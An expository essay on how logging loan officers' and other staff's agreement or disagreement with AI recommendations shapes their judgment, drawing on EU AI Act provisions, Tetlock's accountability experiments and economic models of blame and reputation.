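# How logging agreement and disagreement with AI affects the people who decide

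## What a log of human and AI decisions records, and who reads it

A decision log is a stored record of the advice an AI system gave, the decision a person then made and, in some systems, the person's reasons. Banks, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems that recommend an action and leave the final choice to an employee, and the log lets someone check afterwards who decided what. Organisations usually defend such logs as a safeguard, because they need to know whether employees actually correct the system. But employees know about the log too, and may decide differently because a supervisor could later see that they disagreed with the system, or that they never do. Researchers have seldom varied the log itself, so most of the evidence on how people respond comes from related situations, such as committees whose debates became public or workers under electronic monitoring.

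### One logged decision

When a bank's software assesses a loan application for a loan officer, for example, it writes the first part of the log entry automatically. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes a tool for finding gaps in compliance with EU AI law, lists the fields each entry should have: an identifier for the AI system, a time stamp, a reference to the input, the output, an identifier for the human operator and any risk flags. The tool also marks a log as deficient if its entries don't link to the version of the system that produced them. Later reviewers need that link because the current version might no longer give the same advice.

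Software recommends that a loan officer decline an application, perhaps with a score and a short explanation. The officer reads the file and decides. *TRUST-ESD* (2026), a design for AI advice to company managers, gives an example of what a log may record at this point. Each record holds the case, the options, the recommended option, its scores for things like utility and risk, the explanation, and whether the manager accepted, revised or overrode the recommendation. It has no field for what the manager thought before seeing the advice.

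*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists more than three ways an air traffic controller can respond to an AI's recommendation. The controller can accept it, override it, adjust its parameters, ask pilots or supervisors for verification, switch off some AI functions for a while, or pass the matter to technical support or to later evaluation. A log with three buttons would record the same value for a controller who checks with a pilot before accepting and one who accepts at once, although they behaved very differently.

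Many systems open the reason field only when the person overrides the AI. An officer who follows the advice clicks once, while one who departs from it picks a code from a menu or types a sentence. Trials are needed to show whether that extra effort deters overrides. Either way, reviewers will find explanations for disagreements and none for agreements. The reason field will be blank for an officer who followed bad advice after an hour's thought and for one who followed it without opening the file.

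An institution can require a reason for a decision regardless of what a machine recommended. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) points to two rules that work this way. In content moderation, an enforcement decision must cite the policy provision behind it. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires documentation of the reasoning behind a diagnosis or treatment. According to the paper, an explanation must record the reasoning as it occurred, so a summary written afterwards does not count. A sentence that the officer types after pressing "override" meets that standard poorly.

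The entry ends with a time stamp. If the log also records when the advice appeared, a reviewer can work out how long the officer took to decide, which is weak evidence of how carefully she considered the case.

Somebody may reopen the entry months later, often because something went wrong. By then the reviewer may know how the loan turned out, which the officer could not have known when she decided. Repayment can also be observed only for loans that were approved. If the officer approves a loan the software recommended declining and the borrower defaults, the log links her override to a loss. If she had followed the recommendation, nobody would have learned whether the applicant would have repaid. For the same reason, nobody can check an override from "approve" to "decline". An officer who has noticed this has a motive to follow a recommendation to decline, however good her own judgment is.

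### Who reads the log

What the officer has to fear or hope for from the log depends on who reads it. Her supervisor can use it to calculate how often each officer overrides the AI, compare her rate with her colleagues' and bring it to her appraisal. According to the law firm DLA Piper, a 2026 checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, includes decision logs, audit trails, management metrics and reviews after failures among its control points. The checklist also calls for oversight to be clearly defined and properly documented (EDPS, 2026).

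An auditor samples entries to check whether staff followed the procedure, and cares whether the record is complete and unaltered. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes this a principle for AI agents (software that carries out long chains of actions by itself), requiring that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify what happened from logs that reveal tampering. The principle concerns the agent's conduct, but when a person approves its actions, the same logs record her conduct too.

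A court reads a single entry closely to learn who decided, on what information, and whether the stated reason is sound. The entry may help or hurt the officer as well as the bank. A safety team has little interest in names and reads many entries to find patterns, such as a type of application on which experienced officers keep rejecting the AI's advice. The applicant, if she gets to see the entry at all, wants to know whether a person considered her case and whether she has grounds to contest the result.

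Regulators want to know whether the human played a meaningful part in the decision. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that the Dutch Data Protection Authority developed guidelines on meaningful human intervention. A regulator with that concern might well take a log with no overrides as a sign of rubber-stamping. The same override can therefore be seen as disobedience by a supervisor, as a working safeguard by a regulator and as a fault report by the safety team. The officer often does not know which of them will read it.

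The law firm Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025) summarises earlier EDPS advice that operators should have the authority to act independently "without fear of repercussions". That is hard to promise a loan officer when the person who sets her bonus can see all her overrides. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which is about decisions to release or scale frontier AI models, proposes a single record that a supervisor reads in full and the public sees in summary. The summary covers who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what followed, but omits the challengers' names so that a junior person can object without a penalty. This protects people from public exposure, but it would do little for a loan officer who is worried about her own manager unless the bank also restricted what the manager could see.

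### Override, reliance and automation bias

An override is a final decision that differs from the AI's recommendation. Anyone with the log can count overrides, but organisations have to decide which borderline cases qualify. If the software recommends a loan of 10,000 euros and the officer approves 8,000, her decision differs from the recommendation, but it would count as "revise" on a form like the one in *TRUST-ESD*.

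Reliance is harder to see. It means adopting the AI's recommendation after one's own judgment differed from it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's level of reliance as a conditional probability:

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

Here $a$ is the final decision, $y^{AI}$ is the AI's recommendation and $y^{H}$ is the answer the person would have given without it. The formula leaves out cases where $y^{H}$ and $y^{AI}$ are the same, because the person could not have switched to the AI's answer. It also requires knowing $y^{H}$.

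Suppose two loan officers, Anna and Boris, each decide 100 applications, and each ends up with the AI's answer in 90 of them. Anna had reached that answer on her own in all 90, and in the remaining 10 she disagreed and kept her own answer. Boris had reached the AI's answer on his own in only 70. In the other 30 he disagreed at first, then switched to the AI's answer in 20 and kept his own in 10.

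| | Agreed from the start | Disagreed, then gave way | Disagreed and held out | Final decisions matching the AI | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0/10 = 0 |
| Boris | 70 | 20 | 10 | 90 | 20/30 = 2/3 |

The log shows 10 overrides each for Anna and Boris. Anna has never changed her mind because of the software, while Boris does so two times out of three, but a manager reading the log would conclude that they treat the software alike.

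The gap can be larger still. Let $M$ be the share of final decisions that match the AI and $A$ the share of first judgments that did, and assume that people who agree at the outset stay with that answer. Then

$$M = A + \gamma(1 - A), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma = \frac{M - A}{1 - A}.$$

With $M = 0.9$, reliance is 0.9 if the person never agreed with the AI at first, 0.8 if she agreed in half the cases, and 0 if she agreed in 90% of them. An override rate of 10% is therefore compatible with any reliance from 0 to 0.9. Narrowing this range requires recording the person's first judgment before the advice appears. Guo and colleagues describe an experimental design in which participants decide 20 cases alone and then decide the same 20 with the AI's help. A bank that used this design would need its staff to decide every case twice.

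Two thirds also doesn't mean that Boris relies too much. Guo and colleagues' standard is a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, and picks the answer with the better expected payoff. Boris over-relies if his $\gamma$ is above that decision-maker's and under-relies if it is below. Even at exactly the right level, he could do badly by accepting the AI's answer in the 20 cases where his own was better. Guo and colleagues measure the loss from relying too much or too little separately from the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad.

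Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated cues instead of checking other information. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies and distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation without verifying it, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

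The pilots had cockpit instruments that contradicted the checklist. Jovchevski and colleagues count following a wrong cue as automation bias only when the person has such contrary evidence within reach; otherwise it is just a mistake. They call the bias weak when the person never consults that evidence and strong when she knows of it and follows the machine anyway. A log seldom distinguishes these cases. It may show that Boris accepted a bad recommendation, but not whether he looked at the applicant's bank statements first, unless it also tracks which documents he opened. Errors of omission can leave even less of a record, since a system that raised no alarm may have produced no recommendation to log.

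CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, warns that decision-makers may accept a system's suggestions blindly or reject them on principle, and that either habit can produce worse results than the system would alone. Jovchevski and colleagues, drawing on an earlier review, list how accountability is distributed as one factor that affects how often automation bias occurs. This is a reason to expect a log to change a person's behavior, since it makes it easier to hold her to account.

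### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act classes software that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the amended text. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. For credit software, it does not mention the loan officer's decision, her reasons or her first judgment. A bank that logs those does so by choice or under other rules.

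Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and organisations must tell people when they use the system to help make decisions about them. Article 26 does not require the employer to tell the officer which people will read her entries.

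None of these three articles applies yet. An amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit assessment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Systems already in use before those dates fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

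### Four effects a log might have

The most common worry is that a log weakens independent judgment. An officer who expects to get in trouble whenever she overrides the AI may stop forming her own view before she reads its advice. Or she may form one but keep it to herself because the log would record it (a chilling effect).

A related worry is conformity, meaning that more final decisions match the machine's. Conformity can rise only slightly even when a person stops judging cases independently. If Anna stopped reading her files and accepted every recommendation, she would go from judging 100 cases independently to judging none, but the log would show only that her 10 overrides had disappeared.

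Many logs are kept in the hope that someone who may have to explain a decision will read the file more closely and reason more carefully. Psychologists who study accountability have looked at when that happens. Better reasoning could raise or lower the number of overrides, so the test is whether people now override the AI in the right cases.

Recent experiments suggest that people who expect others to see how much they rely on an AI may rely on it less than they should, for fear of looking unskilled or lazy. This works against the pressure to conform, and which pressure is stronger may depend on the fields in the log. An ordinary log shows overrides, but if a bank adds a field for Boris's first judgment to measure his reliance, his manager can also see the 20 times he changed his judgment to match the AI's.

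## How expecting to answer to others changes judgment

A loan officer who knows that her supervisor can read the log may prepare to justify her decisions, even if the supervisor never asks about them. Psychologists call this accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgment to others, with consequences if they find the justification poor. Much of the theory comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. According to Sluga's dissertation on accountability, *Hour of Judgment*, Tetlock complained that laboratory studies tended to put people in a "social vacuum", where they had no reason to care what anyone thought of their answers. His own theory describes people who expect to defend their decisions before an audience and want to spend no more effort on this than they have to.

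### Three ways to prepare for an audience

Suppose Boris thinks a loan application is sound, but the software recommends declining it. If he knows that his manager agrees with the software, and he hasn't yet committed himself, he can save himself trouble by adopting the manager's view. Tetlock called this shortcut the acceptability heuristic. If Boris doesn't know what his manager thinks, he can't take the shortcut, so he has a motive to work out what critics on either side might object to before he decides. Tetlock called this preemptive self-criticism. If Boris has already approved the loan, backing down could make him look weak, so he puts his effort into finding reasons why he was right, a response known as defensive bolstering.

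Bolstering can make losses worse. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) cites an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. Similarly, if Boris, a loan officer, overrides the software and the borrower falls behind, he may be tempted to extend more credit, because a default would make the override on his record look like a mistake.

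People can also combine these strategies. Someone who doesn't know her audience's views might guess at them, shift her own view partway toward that guess and still think through the objections.

### The 1989 experiment

Tetlock and colleagues tested all three strategies together. They asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. They promised one group that their answers would stay anonymous. They told everyone else to expect a taped discussion in which they would have to justify their opinions to another participant. Some learned nothing about their partner's politics, some learned that the partner was consistently liberal, and others learned that the partner was consistently conservative.

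The researchers also varied whether participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before or after marking their position on rating scales. In both cases, the accountable participants knew about the discussion before they began.

Two coders scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for "integrative complexity", a measure of how many sides of a question a person sees and how well she connects them. A participant who said only that the death penalty is barbaric scored 1. One who weighed disgust at some crimes against the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3. The table gives the averages across the four issues. Attitudes are also scored from 1 to 7, and higher numbers are more liberal.

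| Expected to answer to | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, position marked first | Attitude, thoughts written first | Attitude, position marked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Partner with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal partner | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative partner | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Participants who wrote their thoughts first and knew their partner's politics shifted their views toward the partner's. Those who didn't know stayed close to the anonymous group's position but thought about the issues in a more complex way. The improvement was small, since their average complexity score was 2.05, well below the 3 given for plainly seeing two sides.

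The results were quite different for people who marked their position first. Their attitudes hardly varied with the audience, and the accountable ones wrote simpler thoughts than the anonymous ones. Anonymous participants' thoughts were about equally complex in either order, so taking a position simplified people's thinking only when they also expected to defend it.

Conformity appeared only among participants who had written out their thoughts first. This surprised Tetlock and colleagues, who had expected it to be quick and automatic, whether or not people had time to think. They concluded that these participants had tried to imagine how their partner saw the issue and had taken on some of that view. If loan officers do the same, giving Boris more time with a file after he has seen the recommendation won't necessarily protect his independence, because he might spend it working out why the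 bank would want to decline.

The written thoughts also help distinguish losing one's own judgment from hiding it. People expecting a liberal partner wrote more liberal thoughts per issue than people expecting a conservative one (2.00 against 1.49) and fewer conservative ones (0.49 against 0.93). Controlling for these thoughts reduced the shift in stated attitudes but did not eliminate it, so participants seem to have partly changed their minds and partly changed only what they said. In a Government Executive interview (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band" shifts, in which people move to the audience's position and snap back when the audience leaves. An officer who overrides less often because of a log might have changed her mind or might only be going along. If the bank stopped logging, she would presumably return to her own judgment only in the second case.

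The experiment's conditions were unlike those in a bank. Political opinions have no right answers, so the complexity score measures how people reasoned, not whether they were correct. The audience was a fellow participant with no power over anyone's salary, and most participants leaned liberal, which probably made them less willing to move toward a conservative partner. A manager who sets bonuses could well influence people more than a stranger in a study, but the 1989 experiment didn't measure how much more.

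### Whether the AI's advice shows what the institution wants

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that accountability brings out open-minded, self-critical thought only under fairly special conditions. People have to learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion. They must not know the audience's views, and they must believe that the audience wants accuracy, cares more about how they reached a judgment than about the result, knows the subject reasonably well and has a legitimate reason to ask.

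For a decision log, the condition about unknown views matters most, and whether it holds depends on how Boris interprets the AI's recommendation. He has good reasons to treat it as the bank's own view, since the bank chose the software, paid for it and may have set its cut-off to match the risk it wants to take. If he does, he can infer from a recommendation to decline roughly what the bank would do, and Tetlock's theory predicts that he will go along with it.

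Boris could also see the recommendation as one more document in the file. His manager may have told him that the software is often wrong about self-employed applicants, or he may expect a regulator worried about rubber-stamping to read the log. In that case he knows what the software recommends but not what the reader of the log will think of it, and the theory predicts that he will reason more carefully. Two banks could therefore install the same software and log and see opposite effects on their staff.

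The manager may have views about the pattern of decisions rather than the individual case. A manager who has never opened the application can still dislike high override rates, perhaps because each override takes time. If Boris knows this, he knows what his manager wants before he reads the application.

If a bank wanted its officers not to know their reviewers' views, it could ask reviewers to judge sampled cases themselves before seeing the software's answer or the officer's. It could also sample agreements as often as overrides. Officers would then gain little from guessing what reviewers think, but they would have to believe that reviewers really work this way. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, doubts that people often face an audience whose views they don't know, since in many real situations they know who will judge them, such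 as their managers or voters.

Evidence from working professionals supports this doubt. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) had staff from several advertising agencies take part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to. Because these staff had colleagues and clients to please, they are better stand-ins for loan officers than participants who expect one conversation with a stranger.

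### The other conditions, applied to a log

A manager who wants accuracy would care as much about a bad recommendation that Boris accepted as about a good one that he rejected. Officers will think that a manager who reads only the overrides is looking for disobedience. The manager's goals might matter even when officers know her views. People who want to get along with their audience have reason to conform, while people who want to be right can answer to the same audience and keep their own opinions. A bank that convincingly rewarded correct decisions might get some independence even from officers who know that management likes the software.

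An ordinary log hardly meets the condition about process, because it shows little of how the officer reached her decision. Tetlock's group has itself qualified the case for judging people by process, and *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* discusses issues that the research behind it has overlooked.

An experienced lender who reads "income looks unstable" in a loan officer's explanation will ask which income, and over what period. A reader who doesn't know lending can only check that the officer wrote something, and an officer who knows this has little reason to think harder than that requires. Monthly override rates give officers even less reason to think carefully, because someone who sees only the rates can't tell a good override from a bad one.

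Whether staff see the log as legitimate depends a great deal on what the bank told them about it. Suppose the bank introduced it as a way to improve the software, and Anna later finds her overrides quoted in her appraisal. She will probably see the next request for reasons as an attempt to collect evidence against her. She might still write careful reasons, but to protect herself rather than to find out whether she was right.

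Since a log can have several readers, officers may also face audiences who disagree. This differs from facing an audience with unknown views, because an officer who knows that her manager wants fewer overrides and the regulator wants more can't satisfy both by thinking harder about the case. Green, Visser and Tetlock (2000), in *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, studied two kinds of response. People may look for a complex compromise, which takes effort, or evade the decision by passing it to someone else, putting it off or leaving the situation. In a bank, evasion could mean referring the case to a senior colleague or asking the applicant for another payslip. Neither appears in the log as an override, so a bank might see its override rate fall and conclude that officers trusted the software more.

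### Before and after the decision

Timing plays a large role in Tetlock's theory. A log involves two moments that are easy to confuse: when the person learns that she will have to answer for her judgment, and when she writes down her reasons.

Accountability is pre-decisional when people learn before forming a judgment that they will have to answer for it, and post-decisional when they learn this only afterwards. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's 1985 theory paper, describes his experiment with a murder trial, in which accountable participants processed the evidence more carefully only if they knew before seeing it that they would have to justify themselves. This makes sense, because someone who finds out after reading the evidence carelessly can't go back and read it with more attention. Tetlock and colleagues report that accountability in this kind of task also made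 people less attached to their first impressions. That could help a loan officer who sees the software's recommendation before opening the file, since the recommendation is then her first impression.

Officers usually know about a log from the day they start using the system, so most logging is pre-decisional in this sense. The exception is a log whose purpose changes. If an investigation draws on entries that staff thought no one would read, they face questions about decisions they can no longer change and can only defend.

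The reason field, by contrast, usually opens after the officer has chosen to override, so she is in a similar position to the participants who marked their attitude before writing their thoughts. Their thoughts matched their attitudes more closely than those of participants who wrote first (correlations of 0.74 for liberal thoughts and −0.76 for conservative ones, compared with 0.60 and −0.58). After clicking "override", Boris may therefore type a one-sided case for what he did and leave out his doubts. The safety team that reads it could think that he was more certain, and the software more clearly wrong, than was the case.

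The 1989 results suggest that asking for the reason before the decision would help only in some banks. Writing thoughts first was associated with more complex reasoning when participants didn't know their audience's views, and with conformity when they did. So if a bank's officers believe that management sides with the software, asking them for reasons earlier could make them agree with the software more often.

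Recording the officer's own judgment before she sees the advice, which is the way to measure reliance, raises a similar difficulty. The participants who took a position first did not shift toward their partner's politics, which suggests that committing early would protect independent judgment. But they also defended their position more narrowly. An officer who has entered "approve" in the log and then sees a well-founded recommendation to decline might look for reasons to keep her answer. She could then rely on the software too little in the cases where its advice would improve her decision. No one in the 1989 study received advice after committing, so this is a prediction from the theory, not a finding.

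### How well the theory has held up

The largest review of the experiments is more favourable to accountability than the list of conditions might suggest. In *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) summarised 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016 and found many desirable effects on decisions and behaviour. They also warned that the findings don't always carry over to public administration. According to their supplement, they searched databases for the words "accountability" and "experiment" and followed up earlier reviews, so they could easily have missed a study of workers under surveillance that never used the word "accountability".

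The warning about carrying results over has a lot to do with who took part. The review in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* found that 83% of the studies took place in a laboratory and 73% used mostly student samples. To improve on this, the researchers ran their own experiment, giving professional regulators and students a regulatory case with incomplete and conflicting information, modelled on one of Tetlock's 1983 studies. Regulators who expected to explain their judgment took longer over it, recalled the information more accurately and did not give undue weight to whatever they had read last. The regulators were also more accurate than the students. This is encouraging for loan officers, who are professionals too, although the task was still artificial and the regulators were not shown a machine's answer.

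Other studies found smaller effects. In the two experiments of *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, participants had to justify how they had reached some of their judgments. This made them less confident in those judgments but did not change their accuracy or how they made judgments. If logging had the same effect, it could be a problem, because an officer might defer to the software only because she doubts herself. Hall and colleagues (2015) list other harms that researchers have linked to accountability, such as more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

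Wilkins points out two gaps that matter particularly for logs. In the earlier experiments, the researcher was usually in the room and looked like an authority figure, whereas a log is read by someone who is absent, if it is read at all. Most experiments were also short, so nobody knows how long the effects last. An officer who took great care over her first fifty logged decisions might take much less over the next thousand if no one ever asked about any of them.

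Research on AI advice has only begun to address these questions. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) calls for more work on the subject and describes a 2023 study in which pressure from responsibility overrode people's logical reasoning and made their reliance on the AI less appropriate. This suggests that making people responsible may not be enough to make them use the advice well.

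Accountability can also change which errors people make without reducing the total. Tetlock and Mellers report mixed results in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, which discusses how intelligence agencies should hold their analysts to account. Accountable people have given better calibrated probabilities and taken contrary evidence more seriously, but they have also become more averse to risk and paid more attention to barely relevant details. An officer who expects questions might therefore override a sound recommendation because of a striking but irrelevant item in the file, which she can then enter in the reason field.

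Tetlock and Mellers illustrate the problem with three forecasters who are equally good at telling countries that are building nuclear weapons from countries that are not. Some countries of each kind look alike on the available evidence, so all three forecasters will make mistakes however strongly their superiors hold them to account. They differ in how much evidence they require before raising the alarm, so one misses more real cases and another raises more false alarms. Loan officers face the same uncertainty about which applicants will repay. If a log makes Anna more afraid of a default than of turning away a good customer, she will decline more doubtful applications without necessarily getting better at telling which applicants would have repaid.

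## Formal models of reputation and blame when choices are visible

Tetlock and Mellers's forecasters differed in how much evidence they needed before raising the alarm. Economists use the same kind of threshold to model people who decide with advice, and they work out how blame or reputation would move it. The models show which assumptions lead to conformity and which lead to needless overrides, and small changes in the assumptions matter a great deal. They can't show that people behave this way.

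### An illustration

Suppose the software recommends declining a loan. After reading the file, Anna thinks the software is right with probability $p$. If she overrides it and is wrong, she loses $o$. If she follows it and is wrong, she loses $f$. Following it may also lose her $k$, the damage to her image when her manager sees that she went along with a machine. These are Anna's losses, and the bank's may differ.

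Overriding costs her $po$ on average, and following costs her $(1-p)f + k$. She therefore overrides when

$$po < (1-p)f + k, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < \frac{f+k}{o+f}.$$

| $o$ | $f$ | $k$ | Anna overrides when $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

With equal error costs and no image concern, Anna picks whichever answer she thinks is more likely to be right. If a wrong override costs her three times as much as a wrong acceptance, she will accept a recommendation that she thinks has a 70% chance of being wrong. With $k = 0.2$ and equal error costs, she will override a recommendation that she thinks has a 55% chance of being right.

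In the last row, blame and image concern cancel out, and Anna chooses as she would if nobody were watching. A bank that compared override rates before and after introducing a log would therefore find no change, and might wrongly conclude that its officers didn't care about the log.

### Blame for going against the recommendation

A wrong override may be worse for the person who made it than a wrong agreement because it is harder to defend. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) builds a model on this assumption. An algorithm recommends a safe or a risky action, and a person with information the algorithm lacks chooses between them. She and the algorithm's designer want to avoid the same errors, but she suffers an extra loss if she overrides the recommendation and is wrong. Her rule for overriding is the one in the illustration with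 $k = 0$, and the extra loss is part of $o$.

McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons for the extra loss. The first is institutional. Bad outcomes set off audits, and a doctor facing a malpractice claim has to show that he followed accepted practice. The second is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If Anna treats the recommendation as her reference point, a wrong override feels like a loss and a correct one like a gain. When both errors are equally bad and losses weigh three times as much as gains, $o = 3$ and $f = 1$. A log should matter much more in the institutional case, because an officer who is only loss averse would conform even if nobody kept a record.

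Decision makers are also likely to be blamed more for one kind of error than the other. A patient harmed because a doctor skipped a test may sue, while an unnecessary test causes the doctor little trouble. A judge who jails a harmless defendant never learns that the defendant would have stayed out of trouble. Loan officers likewise never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so they have more to fear from overriding "decline" than from overriding "approve".

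McLaughlin and Spiess give an example that lets us calculate how much fear of blame increases errors. A person and an algorithm each see a different number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the risky action turns out badly if the numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends the safe action when its number is above one half. Suppose that wrongly taking the risky action and wrongly taking the safe one are equally bad. By McLaughlin and Spiess's formulas, a person with no fear of blame overrides 25% of the safe recommendations, and 12.5% of her decisions in these cases are wrong. If blame makes a wrong override three times as bad for her as wrongly following the recommendation, she overrides half as often and is wrong in about 15.6% of these cases.

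Someone who is certain that the algorithm is wrong still overrides it however large the penalty, because she expects no error and so no blame. The penalty instead deters overrides by people with useful but inconclusive information. In some settings, losing these overrides does so much harm that people would decide better without any recommendation. But McLaughlin and Spiess also point out that extra conformity can improve decisions if the person's own priorities differ from the organisation's. For example, it might help a bank whose officers approve their friends' applications.

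They also consider a flat cost $d$ for any departure from the recommendation, whether or not it proves wrong. Having to type a reason for each override is one such cost. It lowers the threshold from $f/(o+f)$ to $(f-d)/(o+f)$, so if $d$ is larger than $f$, Anna will follow a recommendation she knows is wrong. Rules that require a reason could therefore suppress even overrides that fear of blame would not, although for a consequential decision the effort of typing a sentence is presumably far smaller than $f$.

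McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should sometimes give no recommendation, especially when it is uncertain, so that the person has nothing to override and faces no extra blame. They prove that, if the absence of a recommendation carries no blame, a designer can always set the algorithm so that it and the person together do at least as well as the better of the two alone. A bank could try this cheaply, but it would have to make sure that reviewers don't infer a recommendation when none is given.

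### Conformity without blame

Boris might conform even if nobody would blame him for a wrong override. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005), the agent wants only to look able. The person who employs him (the principal) benefits from seeing the consequences of his actions, but can be worse off if she sees the actions themselves.

His numerical example can be set in a bank. Boris, a bank officer, must say whether a payslip is a forgery, and the applicant's employer later confirms the truth. Half the payslips are forgeries. Half the officers are skilled, and neither Boris nor his manager knows whether Boris is. Skilled officers always recognise a forgery, but can only guess when a payslip is genuine. Unskilled officers guess every time. Boris cares only about his manager's estimate of the probability that he is skilled, which starts at 1/2.

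Suppose the manager sees Boris's answer and expects him to say what he really thinks. Once the truth comes out, the manager estimates how likely Boris is to be skilled.

| | It was a forgery | It was genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Boris said "forgery" | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Boris said "genuine" | 0 | 1/2 |

Skilled officers never miss a forgery, so missing one would prove that Boris is unskilled. Calling a genuine payslip a forgery does not hurt his reputation, because skilled and unskilled officers make that mistake equally often.

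Now a payslip looks genuine to Boris. He knows officers are wrong often enough that it still has a 1/3 chance of being a forgery. If he says "genuine", he can expect an estimate of $\frac13 \times 0 + \frac23 \times \frac12 = \frac13$. If he says "forgery", he can expect $\frac13 \times \frac23 + \frac23 \times \frac12 = \frac59$. So he says "forgery" and ignores what he saw.

The manager can work this out too, and stops expecting honest reports. If Boris doesn't randomise, he gives the same answer whatever he sees, so he is right half the time and his manager learns nothing about his skill.

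If the manager learns only whether Boris was right, the manager can't tell which answer he gave. A correct answer raises the manager's estimate of his skill from 1/2 to 3/5, and a wrong one lowers it. His best way to look skilled is to be right as often as possible, so he reports honestly and is right 5/8 of the time. The manager gets better answers and learns more about Boris than if the manager also saw which answer he gave. Economists have had a chance to test this prediction at central banks that began to publish their debates.

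Seeing the action isn't always harmful. It was harmful here because skill helped only with forgeries, which made "forgery" the answer that a skilled officer was more likely to give. Prat derives the exact condition. Let $D_F$ be the skilled officers' advantage in accuracy on forgeries and $D_G$ their advantage on genuine payslips. Let $q_F$ and $q_G$ be the shares of forgeries and of genuine payslips that look like forgeries to the average officer, and let $R$ be the odds that a payslip is a forgery. When the manager sees the answers, honest reporting can last only if

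$$R\,\frac{q_G}{q_F} \;\le\; \frac{D_G}{D_F} \;\le\; R\,\frac{1-q_G}{1-q_F}.$$

In the example, $D_G/D_F$ is 0 and the lower limit is 2/3, so honesty breaks down. If skilled officers also judged genuine payslips perfectly, the ratio would be 1 and the limits would be 1/3 and 3, so Boris could safely be honest.

Prat's model has no algorithm in it, but a software recommendation that Boris and his manager both see would change the odds $R$. If skill helps equally with both kinds of payslip, the condition is simply that the average officer must be right at least as often as the software. If he is right less often, the bank would want him to follow the software anyway. A visible recommendation is more dangerous when skilled people are known for spotting one kind of case, such as fraud, and the software flags a case as that kind. An officer who doubts the fraud alert then has good reason to keep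 quiet.

### Overriding to look skilled

Boris didn't know how skilled he was. Prat notes that an agent who did know could show his confidence through his choice. This would weaken the pressure to conform, but not enough to overturn Prat's main results. In *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, Weitzner (2024) gives workers this knowledge, adds an algorithm, and finds the opposite distortion, too little conformity.

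In his model, a worker forecasts an outcome with two possible values. The worker has his own hunch and sees the algorithm's forecast. His manager sees both forecasts and eventually the outcome, but not the hunch. Skilled workers are more accurate than the algorithm, and unskilled workers are less accurate. The firm wants skilled workers to use their own judgment and unskilled ones to copy the algorithm.

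Weitzner proves that an arrangement in which only skilled workers override the algorithm can't last. A single override would prove that a worker was skilled, so unskilled workers would start overriding too. But if unskilled workers always followed their own judgment, an override would reveal little about skill, and they would do better to copy the algorithm and be right more often. In the only equilibrium where forecasts carry information about skill, skilled workers always follow their own judgment, and unskilled workers sometimes do so when they disagree with the algorithm.

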